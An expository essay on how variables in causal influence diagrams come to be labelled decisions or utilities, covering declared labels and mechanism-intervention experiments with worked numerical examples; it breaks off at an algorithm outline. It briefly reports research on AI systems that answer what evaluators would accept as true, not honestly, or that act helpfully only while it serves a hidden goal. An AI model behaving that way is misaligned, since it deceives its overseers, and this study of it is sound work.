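# Identifying Decision and Utility Variables in Causal Influence Diagrams

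## Influence diagrams and the labels they put on variables

A causal influence diagram is a graphical model of a decision problem. It consists of variables, arrows from causes to their effects, and a label that marks each variable as a decision, utility, or chance variable. An agent chooses the value of a decision variable, given what it knows at the time. The agent tries to maximize the expected value of a utility variable. All other variables are chance variables. A diagram can represent, for example, a firm setting a price or a recommender system picking the next post to show a user.

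The older form of influence diagram, whose arrows need not represent causes, comes from decision analysis. Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* takes its definition of these diagrams from Howard and Matheson (1981). Analysts used them to help people make good decisions, so whoever drew one could normally ask the client which choices were open and what the client wanted. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead used influence diagrams to predict what a machine-learning system will do when its training optimises some objective. More recently, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. In this newer use there is often no client to ask, which raises the question of what justifies labelling a variable as a decision or a utility.

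### Causal graphs and interventions

Without its labels, a causal influence diagram is an ordinary causal graph. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, and the arrows never form a cycle. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it. The graph shows which variables affect which, but not how or how much. A structural causal model adds this information by giving each variable a function that computes its value from its parents and a noise term, which represents everything the modeller left out. The noise terms have a probability distribution, which together with the functions determines the distribution of all the other variables.

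Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, works this out for the smoking lesion, a standard puzzle in decision theory. Some people have a genetic lesion (G) that makes them more prone to smoke (A) and also more prone to cancer (Y). Smoking and cancer both affect the person's utility (U). The model has four equations:

```
G := f_G(ε_G)
A := f_A(G, ε_A)
Y := f_Y(G, A, ε_Y)
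U := f_U(A, Y, ε_U)
```

Each ε is a noise term. The equations use := instead of = because the right-hand side determines the left, not the reverse.

An intervention is a change that comes from outside the system. A hard intervention on A replaces the equation for A with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. If everyone were forced to smoke, nobody's genes would change, since G is upstream of A, but cancer and utility would take the values that the last two equations give for A = 1. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, notes that seeing smoke makes fire more likely, but turning on a smoke machine need not.

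The difference in average utility between smokers and non-smokers, E(U | A=1) − E(U | A=0), mixes the effect of smoking with the effect of the lesion, which smokers have more often. The effect of smoking alone is E(U(1)) − E(U(0)), where U(a) is the utility a person would have if an intervention set A to a.

A soft intervention replaces the rule by which a variable depends on its parents, but need not fix the variable at one value. For example, a tobacco tax might make everyone less likely to smoke, while people with the lesion remain more likely to smoke than others. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) defines soft interventions so that the new rule can also use different parents. A hard intervention is the special case in which the new rule gives the variable the same value regardless of its parents' values.

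Smoking is the act in this puzzle and U is the utility, but their equations, Sjölander's second and fourth, have exactly the same form as the equations for a gene and a tumour. In this basic model, an agent is just one draw of the noise terms. To represent someone who chooses on a principle, Sjölander has to add two variables, one for the decision theory the agent follows and one for the agent's own picture of the world.

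### Decisions, utilities and chance

Causal influence diagrams instead build the distinction into the types of the variables. Squares usually represent decision variables, diamonds utility variables and circles chance variables. An arrow into a chance or utility variable represents causal influence, as before. An arrow into a decision variable, often dotted, is an information link, meaning that the agent knows the parent's value when making the decision. In diagrams with several agents, colours show which decisions and utilities belong to each agent.

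The types also differ in whether the model includes their functions from the start. Chance and utility variables have them, but a decision variable, in Everitt and colleagues' setup, has none until an agent selects one. So the label "decision" marks a variable whose function is left to the agent, who chooses it to increase the quantity labeled "utility".

A decision rule fills the gap. It gives the decision's value, or a probability distribution over its values, for each combination of values of its parents. An agent's policy is the set of all its decision rules. A policy's expected utility is the sum of the agent's utility variables, averaged over all chance outcomes. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

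Everitt and colleagues add the convention that utility variables have no children. *An Algebraic Graphical Model for Decision with Uncertainties, Feasibilities, and Utilities* (2011) has the same rule in its definition of influence diagrams. A utility variable scores what happens, so it doesn't need to cause anything further. But the labels can't be inferred from the shape of the graph alone, because many variables without children matter to nobody, such as the tracks an animal leaves in snow.

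Not everyone follows the convention. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) analyse an actor-critic system, in which an actor picks actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. They take the actor's utility to be Y, the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward, so the critic does best when its prediction is accurate. Y is therefore a utility with a child, the critic's utility.

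### The mouse on ice

The smallest example in Kenton and colleagues has three variables and can be used to try out most of the later argument. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. Its final position is X. A piece of cheese lies on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The arrows run D → X → U. The noise term of U includes the randomness in the cheese's location, which is not a separate variable.

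If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right, which has probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or by slipping left when the cheese is there, which has probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. The total probability is 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30. Because U is always 1 or 0, these probabilities are also the expected utilities of the two choices.

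D has no parents, so the mouse learns nothing useful before it moves, and a policy is just the probability r of going right. Its expected utility is 0.70r + 0.30(1 − r) = 0.30 + 0.40r, which is largest when r = 1, so the optimal policy is to always go right.

Placing the mouse in the right-hand square is a hard intervention on X, and it raises the probability of cheese to 0.9 whatever the mouse chose. Scattering grit on the ice, so that X matches D with probability 0.95, is a soft intervention on X. If the mouse then chooses right, it gets cheese with probability 0.86.

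An information link lets a policy depend on an observed variable. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), a mouse on dry ground observes where the cheese is before it moves. The mouse on ice can do the same if we make the location of the cheese a chance variable S, with one arrow to U and an information link to D. A decision rule must now cover two cases, cheese on the left and cheese on the right, so there are four deterministic rules. Always going right still yields 0.70 and always going left 0.30. Going towards the cheese yields 0.75, since the mouse then misses it only by slipping, and going away from the cheese yields 0.25. The observation is therefore worth 0.05 to this mouse, provided the mouse uses it.

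### What a fixed policy erases

Go back to the mouse that cannot see the cheese, and let it follow the optimal policy. "Always right" supplies the function that D lacked, and the model is complete. Everitt and colleagues give this as a formal construction: add a policy to the functions already in the diagram, and the result is an ordinary structural causal model. In the form that Hammond and colleagues use, the probability of any outcome is a product with one factor for each variable. For the mouse it is

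```
P(d, x, u) = π(d) · P(x | d) · P(u | x)
```

where π is the decision rule. It sits in the product as one conditional distribution among others, and nothing in its form sets it apart from the factor for the ice. With D always equal to right, the product gives these probabilities:

| Final position (X) | Cheese (U) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| right | yes | 0.675 |
| right | no | 0.075 |
| left | yes | 0.025 |
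| left | no | 0.225 |

Suppose we replace the mouse in the middle square with a wind-up toy that always sets off to the right and slips on the ice as often as the mouse did. Let D be the direction in which the toy sets off, X the square where it stops, and U whether the cheese is in that square. The table is the same as for the mouse. Interventions on these variables do not distinguish the two cases either, as the mouse and the toy each reach the cheese with probability 0.30 when turned to the left. The functions for D, X and U are identical in the two cases, so any query on the finished model has the same answer for both. The toy's rule is even optimal, yet few people would say that the toy chose to go right or wanted the cheese.

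Converting a causal influence diagram into a causal model loses information. The diagram and a policy determine the causal model, but several diagrams can lead to the same model, so nobody can recover the original diagram from the model alone. This is true even if we assume that the graph is D → X → U, that utility variables have no children, and that there is at least one decision and at least one utility. U must then be the utility, but the decision could be D, X, or both. For example, X would be a decision if a person stood by the ice and nudged the mouse one way or the other after watching it set off. D would then be what the person observed. If we don't assume that there is an agent, all three could also be chance variables.

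Information links can be lost, just as the labels can. In a causal model of the kind Kenton and colleagues use, an arrow into a variable exists only if the variable's function depends on the parent. If a mouse can see the cheese but goes right regardless, its function for D ignores S. The causal graph then has no arrow from S to D, so it doesn't show that the mouse could have used what it saw.

*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) gives another example, about military deterrence. Its influence diagram distinguishes a country's capabilities (a chance variable) from the deterrent messages it sends (a decision), while the plain causal graph of the same situation does not. MacDermott and colleagues start with a causal network whose variables are unlabelled and ask to what extent some of them can be interpreted as decisions that optimise a utility function.

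If the cheese is mostly on the left for a few weeks, a mouse that learns from experience will probably start going left, while the toy will carry on as before. The finished model can't represent this difference because it holds the rule for D fixed and has no variable for the rule itself. One remedy is to add variables for such rules, called mechanism variables, each of which determines how one ordinary variable depends on its parents.

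There are four main views of what justifies the labels. A modeller may simply declare them as part of stating the problem. They may be inferred from experiments, if changing the consequences of an action changes the action. They may be justified by predictive success, if the hypothesis that D aims at U forecasts D better than a random guess would. Or they may hold only relative to a frame, meaning the modeller's prior choice of variables and of where the system ends, so that two people who model the same mouse differently can label it differently without either being wrong. Which view one accepts affects what one may say about real systems, since people attribute goals very freely: MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, count bacteria, football teams and governments among goal-directed agents. A regulator who concludes that a firm cut its price to ruin a rival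 has labelled the rival's losses as a utility, and the firm may reply that those losses were a side effect. The same doubt arises when an AI system does something alarming. *Position* (2026) points out that the same behaviour can come from ambiguous instructions, role-play, a habit such as "finish the task" instilled by rewards in training, or a genuine internal goal, and a developer who wants to stop the behaviour needs to know which. Good behaviour does not establish what a system's goal is either, since a system with the wrong goal may act helpfully because helpfulness serves that goal for now, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns. Analysts who use these diagrams to work out what an AI system has reason to influence start from the labels, so a mistake there carries over into their conclusions about safety.

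## The view that the modeller declares the decisions and utilities

The oldest and simplest answer is that the labels need no evidence because somebody has the authority to declare them. The analyst's client says what they control and what they value, and the analyst labels the variables to match. For a client who can set a price and wants profit, the price is a decision and profit is a utility. An outsider may think the client is foolish to want only profit, but that doesn't make the diagram wrong.

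### Diagrams drawn for a client

Analysts first used influence diagrams in 1973, to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to measure the value of the information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency collected there. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, the region had too many possible scenarios for a decision tree, which needs a separate branch for every sequence of choices and events. The analysts wanted smaller trees with fewer probabilities to assess. They also found that the diagrams made it easier to talk to experts and policy makers.

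Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, present the diagram as a description that computers can process and "people in all walks of life" can understand. The paper was a technical report in 1981, and Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, introduced its first journal publication. Howard and Matheson give a variable a decision node if a decision maker controls it. In one of their examples, the decision maker could supply everything the diagram needs in conversation. He is unsure about z, assigns it a probability distribution, and will learn its value before he has to set y. So y is a decision, z is a chance variable, and an information link runs from z to y.

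The analyst and the client can be the same person. In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, Dawid (2014) uses the example of having a headache and deciding whether to take two aspirin. X records whether he takes them, and Y is the logarithm of the time until the headache goes away. "I myself can choose X", he writes, so X is a decision variable and has no probability distribution. Y has two distributions, one for each choice. He then states a loss function, which assigns a number to how bad a headache of each length would be, and picks the option with the smaller expected loss. Suppose he counts each hour as a loss of 1 and expects the headache to last three hours without aspirin and one hour with it. Taking aspirin then reduces his expected loss by 2. No experiment could show that his loss function is wrong, because it only has to describe how much he minds headaches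 of different lengths.

Clients sometimes misjudge what they control. A smoker may say that quitting is up to her and then fail to quit. The analyst can deal with this by treating the attempt to quit as the decision and success as a chance variable.

### Causes relative to a list of decisions

Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* goes further and uses the client's decisions to define causation. It starts from three undefined notions borrowed from the statistician Leonard Savage: acts, consequences, and states of the world. A state of the world determines the consequence of each act. Decision variables describe the acts, and chance variables describe the consequences.

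A chance variable is *responsive* to the decisions if, in at least one state that the person considers possible, it would take different values under different acts. A variable can be responsive to a decision without being correlated with it. If you bet on a fair coin, your chance of winning is 1/2 whichever side you pick, so winning is uncorrelated with your bet. But winning is responsive to your bet, because however the coin lands, the other bet would have had the opposite result.

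The definition of a cause builds on this. A set of variables C is a set of causes of x, relative to the decisions D, if x never differs between two acts unless something in C differs too, and no smaller part of C has this property. The first condition is

```
C[S, D₁] = C[S, D₂]  ⇒  x[S, D₁] = x[S, D₂]
```

for every possible state S and every pair of acts D₁ and D₂, where x[S, D₁] is the value that x would take in state S under act D₁.

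Heckerman and Shachter illustrate it with a doctor who decides whether to recommend a treatment (r). The patient may or may not take it (t), and may or may not be cured (c). Each of the two acts has four possible consequences, so there are 4² = 16 conceivable states of the world. Here are four of them:

| Kind of patient | If the doctor recommends it | If the doctor advises against it |
|---|---|---|
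| complier, helped | takes it, cured | does not take it, not cured |
| complier, always cured | takes it, cured | does not take it, cured |
| defier, helped | does not take it, not cured | takes it, cured |
| never taker, not cured | does not take it, not cured | does not take it, not cured |

The doctor rules out four of the sixteen states, those in which the advice changes whether the patient recovers without changing whether the patient takes the treatment. In the remaining twelve, c differs between the two acts only if t does. In some of these, such as the first row, c does differ, so c needs a cause. Taking the treatment is therefore a cause of the cure, relative to the recommendation. The cure is not a cause of taking the treatment, because in the second row t differs while c stays the same.

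The recommendation has no causes because, in this framework, a decision variable is under the decision maker's control and can't have any. Taking the treatment, t, is a chance variable, although most people would say that the patient decides whether to take it. If the analyst worked for the patient, t would be the decision, and the patient would hear the doctor's advice before making it. The two diagrams don't conflict because they are drawn for different clients.

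Causal claims also vary with the list of decisions. Heckerman and Shachter point out that a person can consistently believe that gender is a cause of breast cancer relative to microsurgery on the chromosomes at conception, but not relative to a sex-change operation at birth. The decisions need not be practical, or even possible. To call a gene a cause, a person only has to imagine a clearly specified act that would alter it.

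The mouse on ice shows that causal conclusions can depend on which decisions the modeller lists. Suppose the state of the world determines whether the mouse slips and where the cheese is. Changing the mouse's choice then always changes both its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Relative to that decision alone, the position and getting the cheese are each a cause of the other. Heckerman and Shachter accept that such ties occur and note that a further decision can break them. Suppose an experimenter can also take the cheese away. With the cheese gone, the mouse's choice still changes its position, but the mouse gets no cheese whatever it chooses, so getting the cheese is no longer a cause of its position.

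On this account, the decision labels come first and the causal arrows follow from them. Heckerman's *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, a companion to this work, uses the name "causal influence diagram" for a special class of influence diagrams that represent cause. AI safety research reverses the order by assuming a causal graph and then adding labels. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that these later diagrams automatically meet Heckerman and Shachter's criterion for an influence diagram to be causal enough for their purposes.

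The client also has to supply beliefs, as well as labels, because whether a variable is responsive depends on which states the decision maker believes possible. The analyst must therefore ask questions such as "Would the outcome be the same however you chose?" Heckerman and Shachter report that decision makers are comfortable answering them. A diagram may include a utility variable, but the definition of cause does not use one.

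### Variables that someone can set or leave alone

Unlike Dawid with his headache, a statistician who studies aspirin in other people does not make all the treatment decisions. Some patients take aspirin on their own initiative, perhaps because their headaches are worse, and the statistician wants to know what would happen if someone assigned the treatment. In 2002 Dawid proposed adding a variable for this purpose, called a *regime indicator*. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) writes it as F_T, for a treatment T and a response Y. It has three values: 1 means that someone imposes the treatment, 0 that someone withholds it, and ∅ that no one intervenes on T. The graph F_T → T → Y has no arrow from F_T to Y, which encodes the assumption that the distribution of Y given T is the same in all three regimes. If people with worse headaches take more aspirin, the assumption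 fails, and the graph needs another variable.

The regime indicator has no probability distribution. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) draws it as a box to mark it as a decision, with an arrow only into the variable it intervenes on. T remains an ordinary variable, even if it records what patients chose for themselves. *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012) calls the regime without intervention "idle". Heckerman and Shachter use the same word when they represent chance and decision variables by pairing a variable with an intervention on it. The variable is a chance variable if the intervention is always idle, and a decision if the intervention is never allowed to be idle.

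One could attach such a box to the mouse's direction D, with the values left, right and idle. An experimenter who turns the mouse around sets the box to left. But the experimenter can also turn the wind-up toy around, and the toy's diagram would have the same box in the same place. The box represents what the experimenter can do, so it doesn't show whether the mouse chooses anything when left alone.

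In *Settable Systems*, the economists White and Chalak (2009) give each variable, which they call a *settable variable*, a role indicator. When the indicator is 0, the variable is a response, and its value comes from its own equation. When the indicator is 1, the variable is a setting, and its value comes from outside.

Their example is a learning machine that predicts Y from X with a straight line, α + βX, and minimises the expected squared error. Suppose X averages 2, Y averages 5, X² averages 5 and XY averages 12. If the machine can adjust both α and β, the best line has slope β = 2 and intercept α = 1. If someone holds the slope at 1, the best intercept is 5 − 1 × 2 = 3, so the slope is a setting and the intercept is a response. If someone holds the intercept at 3, the best slope is (12 − 3 × 2)/5 = 1.2, and the roles are reversed.

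The machine's choice is therefore a response with causes. When the slope is held fixed, the slope's value is a direct cause of the best intercept. Heckerman and Shachter do not allow decisions to have causes, because they describe a choice from the point of view of the person making it, for whom it is open. White and Chalak describe the result of somebody else's optimisation.

For White and Chalak, the decision problem fixes the roles of the variables. It specifies what the system optimises and which quantities it may adjust. They object that the standard causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl let researchers choose the status of a variable, so two researchers may study the same thing with inconsistent models. Data can rule out some models but may leave several that fit equally well, and stating the decision problem may then help to choose between them. That is sensible advice,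 though somebody still has to state the problem. White and Chalak also allow modellers to define agents in physical systems that people don't usually think of as agents, including any that minimise energy, such as a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl.

### Building utility variables from stated values

Most of the attention so far has gone to decisions, but Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, gives a procedure for identifying utilities. Vassend proposes that a causal graph should constrain how a person's values depend on one another. For example, the value of taking a headache pill depends on whether you have a headache, because you believe the pill relieves headaches. If you learned that it has no effect, the dependence should disappear.

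Vassend defines the value of x given y as the value that x adds once y is in place:

```
u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)
```

If a patient's recovery is worth 100 and recovery after a short hospital stay is worth 110, the short stay adds 10, given recovery. The condition is that once we know a variable's direct effects, the value it adds doesn't depend on any other variable, except possibly its own causes. This is reasonable only if the graph includes every shared effect of any two of its variables. Someone who enjoys orange juice may value it regardless of their medication, but if the two together cause a nasty side effect, the graph needs a variable for that side effect.

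When the condition holds, total utility is a sum with one term for each variable, namely the value that the variable adds given its direct effects (its children in the graph):

```
u(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Σᵢ u(Xᵢ | children of Xᵢ)
```

In Vassend's worked example, a doctor may give a patient an antibiotic (A). The antibiotic affects symptom relief (S) and adverse reactions (E). Both affect the length of the hospital stay (T) and the patient's welfare (W), and the length of stay also affects welfare. A risk factor (R) makes an adverse reaction more likely.

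The analyst starts at the end of the graph and works backwards, first asking the doctor how good high and low welfare are, then what a long or short stay adds, given welfare. The analyst then asks what relief and adverse reactions each add, given the length of stay and welfare, and finally what the antibiotic adds, given relief and reactions. If the doctor sees nothing good or bad in giving an antibiotic apart from its effects, the last answer is zero.

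To turn the answers into an influence diagram, the analyst creates one utility variable, which Vassend calls a value node, for each variable whose term is not always zero. Arrows run into it from that variable and from the variable's children. In the example four variables receive one:

| Variable | Its value is assessed given | Value node? | Arrows into the value node come from |
|---|---|---|---|
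| Welfare (W) | nothing else | yes | W |
| Length of stay (T) | W | yes | T, W |
| Symptom relief (S) | T, W | yes | S, T, W |
| Adverse reaction (E) | T, W | yes | E, T, W |
| Antibiotic (A) | S, E | no | – |

The total utility is the sum of the four value nodes. The antibiotic has no value node, although it may be the most important variable in the problem, because it affects the expected utility of treating the patient only by changing the probabilities of relief and of a reaction. The risk factor has none either. It matters before the doctor knows whether there will be a reaction, but once we take that as given, it makes no further difference to the utility.

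The value nodes are additional variables without children, so the diagram follows the usual convention for utilities, even though the length of stay is valuable in itself and also affects welfare.

The procedure also makes values easier to revise. If the analyst discovers a shared effect that the graph left out, the analyst needs new answers only about the new variable and its direct causes. But the procedure does not discover what anyone values, because the client has to supply the list of variables that contribute value of their own, which the procedure takes as input along with a causal graph. A hospital manager who cared only about the length of stay would produce one value node from the same graph. A patient who objected to taking medicine as such would add one for the antibiotic. Vassend suggests using the condition to constrain which utilities are inferred from behaviour, since too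 many candidates usually fit, but this does not provide a method for picking one. The procedure doesn't choose the decisions either, and giving the antibiotic is a decision only because the doctor is the one who can give it.

### Stipulated labels in current research

In most recent work on formal models of agents, the modeller still declares which variables are decisions and utilities. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, develop models for economics and computing that can represent limits on an agent's memory and attention. They build on multi-agent influence diagrams, which divide decisions and utilities among several agents, though their own models have a single agent so far. To define a model, the modeller must sort the variables determined inside it into state, decision and utility variables.

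Their first example is a consumer who lives for two periods. Say she has 100 to spend in the first period and consumes 60. She saves the other 40, which grows to 42 at five per cent interest, so with an income of 50 in the second period she can then consume 92. Benthall and Lujan observe that how much to consume now, how much to save and how much to consume later amount to a single choice, since consumption now fixes savings, and in the last period the best plan is to spend everything. They label the two amounts of consumption as decisions and let an equation determine savings. A modeller could equally have labelled savings as the first decision and let consumption be whatever is left, and the consumer's bank statements would look the same. The labelling hardly matters for computing the best plan, which is their purpose.

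*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* stipulates which variables are an AI system's decision and utility. In its example, the system is a weather reporter that receives a question and measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, then gives an answer. The answer is the decision. The utility is the developers' training objective, which is 1 if the answer matches the relevant measurement and 0 otherwise. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so they cannot reward correct answers about it, and the graph has no arrow from sunshine to utility.

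These labels describe the training well, because the developers wrote the objective and can state it, but the trained system may not pursue that objective. The paper's main theorem is that no training strategy based on feedback that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback during training is perfect. The training may instead produce an agent that gives whatever answers human evaluators would judge to be true. The theorem is therefore a reason to read the utility label as a record of what the developers rewarded, not of what the system pursues.

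### When there is no client to ask

The main objection to the declared view is that many of the systems people now want to model have no client to declare their decisions and utilities. A mouse cannot tell an analyst what it controls or what it wants. A firm under investigation can, but it may have reasons to lie. An AI system can answer questions about its goals, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* shows that training it to answer such questions cannot guarantee honest answers.

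Someone else can stand in for the client, but the diagram then represents that person's problem. An experimenter can say which way she will turn the mouse, and a developer can say how he will train the system, but these are their own decisions. They don't make the mouse's direction a decision of the mouse. The lack of a decision maker is a bigger problem for Heckerman and Shachter's definition, which needs one to provide the list of decisions and the beliefs that determine which states are possible. Without one, the analyst has to supply both, so the causal claims depend on the analyst's choices as much as the labels do.

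Declaration also excludes very little. A modeller who may declare that the mouse's direction is a decision and the cheese its utility may declare the same of the wind-up toy. White and Chalak would also allow the modeller to find a decision problem for the marble. The mathematics works equally well in each case.

A defender of the declared view can reply that this is true of all modelling. Every model rests on assumptions that don't come from observation, and should be judged by how well it serves its purpose. Horvitz repeats a common remark among decision analysts that their work is more about generating insight than finding the act with the highest expected utility. If treating a marble as an energy minimiser helps a physicist calculate where it will stop, the physicist has no reason to worry about whether the marble really decides.

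This is a good reply, but it implies that the correctness of the labels can depend on more than the modeller's declaration. A developer designing a training objective can simply declare the utility, but when someone wants to predict what a system will do in new circumstances, a declared label can turn out to be wrong. Suppose a modeller labels the toy's direction as a decision and the cheese as its utility, and expects the toy to act optimally. The prediction is perfect while the cheese is mostly on the right. Suppose the cheese is then moved so that it is on the left with probability 0.9. According to the diagram, the toy will go left and still succeed with probability 0.70. Instead, the toy goes right, as it always has, and its chance of getting the cheese falls to 0.30.

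## The view that a decision is a variable that adapts to its consequences

Unlike a wind-up toy, a mouse that learns from experience follows the cheese when it moves. Kenton and colleagues use this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If they are right, an experimenter doesn't need a client to say which variables are decisions and which are utilities. The experimenter can change what an action leads to, watch whether the action changes, and infer the labels from the responses.

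A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Someone who looked only at the pipe as it is might mistake the rock's size for an excellent decision, because no other size would stop more water. Kenton and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that reasons move an agent's behaviour. Unlike the rock's size, which has nothing to do with the pipe, the firm's price depends on what the firm expects it to achieve.

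If the firm doesn't find out about the change, it will keep its old price and look just like the rock. Such experiments must therefore distinguish changes that an agent knows about from changes that it doesn't.

### Mechanism variables

To represent the difference between the mouse and the toy, Kenton and colleagues give every variable a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on its parents. For the mouse on ice, M_D is the decision rule, M_X is the slipperiness of the ice (the mouse ends up on its chosen side with probability 0.75), and M_U is the distribution of the cheese (on the right with probability 0.9). D, X and U themselves are object-level variables. A mechanised causal graph shows all six:

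```
between object-level variables:    D → X → U
from mechanisms to variables:      M_D → D    M_X → X    M_U → U
between mechanisms:                M_X → M_D    M_U → M_D
```

The new last line shows that the mouse's rule depends on the ice and on where the cheese usually is. These arrows run against the order of events. The mouse's position comes after its choice, but the mechanism for the position affects the rule for the choice, because the mouse chooses based on what it expects to happen. The last line is empty for the toy.

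Many causal methods assume that causal mechanisms are independent, so that changing one leaves all the others unchanged. For example, the physical law by which altitude affects air temperature is the same in every country, although some countries are much higher than others. Hammond and colleagues point out that games break this assumption, because players choose their rules in light of the other mechanisms. Dawid had already drawn variables for mechanisms in 2002, but did not study links between them. Arrows between mechanisms can form a cycle, as when two firms each adjust their pricing rule to the other's, but object-level arrows cannot.

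To make mechanisms measurable, Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse in the middle square repeatedly and letting it learn only from earlier runs. An experimenter changes M_U by changing where the cheese usually is in every run, then waits until the mouse has settled into a habit. The share of later runs in which it goes right measures M_D. An intervention on an object-level variable affects a single run after the mouse has settled, so the mouse can't adapt to it.

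### Changes that only some agents know about

Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions in games with several agents by when they happen. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable in the graph before the agents choose their policies, so they can take it into account. A post-policy intervention changes an object-level variable after they have chosen.

They illustrate the distinction with a hiring game. Half the workers are hard-working and half are lazy. Going to university lowers a hard-working person's payoff by 1 and a lazy person's by 2, and getting the job raises either's payoff by 5. The firm can see whether an applicant has a degree but not whether they are lazy. It gains 3 by hiring a hard-working applicant, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one.

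An equilibrium is a set of policies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. In one equilibrium of this game, nobody goes to university, and the firm hires everyone but would reject a graduate if one applied. Suppose a lottery sends half of the workers to university. If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, it rejects the graduates, who get −1.5 on average. The others still get 5, so the average over all workers is 1.75. If the firm does know, it realises that having a degree is unrelated to character. Hiring a random applicant is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 to the firm, and rejecting one is worth −0.5, so it hires everybody, and the average worker gets 4.25.

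Often only some agents know about a change. A worker may have another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has hiring quotas that the worker doesn't know about. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) extend the framework to such cases. They prove that, no matter which agents know about which interventions, a list of elementary changes can be ordered so that each agent chooses its policy when the game is as that agent sees it. The intervention is pre-policy for an agent that chooses after all the changes and post-policy for one that chooses before any of them.

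One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each serve one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, that one goes free and the other serves five years. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and serve four years in total. Suppose the authorities decide to free both if both cooperate, but tell only Alice. For her, mutual cooperation is now a second equilibrium, but Bob believes the original terms still apply, so he defects. If Alice chooses at random, their expected total is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5 years. The offer increases their expected total sentence because only Alice knows about it.

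An experimenter looking for decisions therefore has to control who knows what. A mouse that never learns of a change looks like the toy. If Alice and Bob both learn of a change and Alice's behaviour shifts, she may be responding to Bob's new policy rather than to the change itself, so the experimenter has to hold Bob's policy fixed.

### Means and ends

Suppose the mouse always learns about lasting changes and then does what is best for it. The experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on its chosen side with probability only 0.25, puts the ice back as it was, and then moves most of the cheese to the left. The expected utilities are:

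| Ice: chance of ending on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Value of going right | Value of going left | The mouse goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

On very slippery ice the mouse sets off away from the cheese and usually slides towards it. The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, so there are arrows from M_X and M_U to M_D. The experimenter must change one mechanism at a time because, as the last row shows, the two changes together cancel out and the mouse looks as if it had noticed neither.

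These responses don't yet show whether the mouse cares about its position only as a way to get cheese or also likes the right-hand square for its own sake, perhaps because it is warmer. To find out, the experimenter tosses a coin after each run to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, regardless of where it stopped. Kenton and colleagues call this a *structural mechanism intervention*, a change to a variable's mechanism that makes the variable independent of its parents. Both directions now give the mouse a 0.5 chance of cheese. Changing the ice from 0.75 to 0.25 therefore gives a mouse that wants only cheese no reason to switch direction, whereas a mouse that also likes the warm square would still switch. If the mouse stops responding to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

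Getting cheese has no further effects in this model, so the experimenter has no such effects to cut. She still has to check that the mouse responds to the cheese's location because of what its choice brings about. After the mouse sets off, she picks it up and tosses a coin to decide which side to put it on. Its choice no longer affects where it ends up, so both directions are again worth 0.5 wherever the cheese usually is. If the mouse now ignores a change from 0.9 to 0.1 in the probability that the cheese is on a given side, its earlier response depended on its choice having an effect.

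These checks are the two tests for a *terminal edge*, an arrow between mechanisms which shows that one variable adapts for the sake of another in its own right. An arrow from M_W to M_V is terminal if it meets both conditions:

1. M_V still responds to M_W in at least some cases when W no longer affects its children.
2. M_V never responds to M_W when V no longer affects its children.

(The paper's informal introduction words the second condition the wrong way round, but its formal definition and its algorithm agree with the version here.)

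*Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a summary for a wider audience, describes terminal edges by the first condition alone. A variation on the toy shows why the second is needed. Suppose the room's temperature affects the ice, and a usually cold room gradually warps the toy's gears until it sets off to the left. The toy's rule then responds to the mechanism for temperature. It would still do so if temperature no longer affected the ice, so the arrow from that mechanism to the rule meets the first condition. But the toy does not change direction for the sake of any consequence. Its gears would warp even if its direction had no effect on anything, so the arrow fails the second condition.

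### Reading off the labels

Kenton and colleagues turn these steps into algorithms. Algorithm 1 takes the results of the experiments and produces a mechanised graph with its terminal edges marked. In outline:

```
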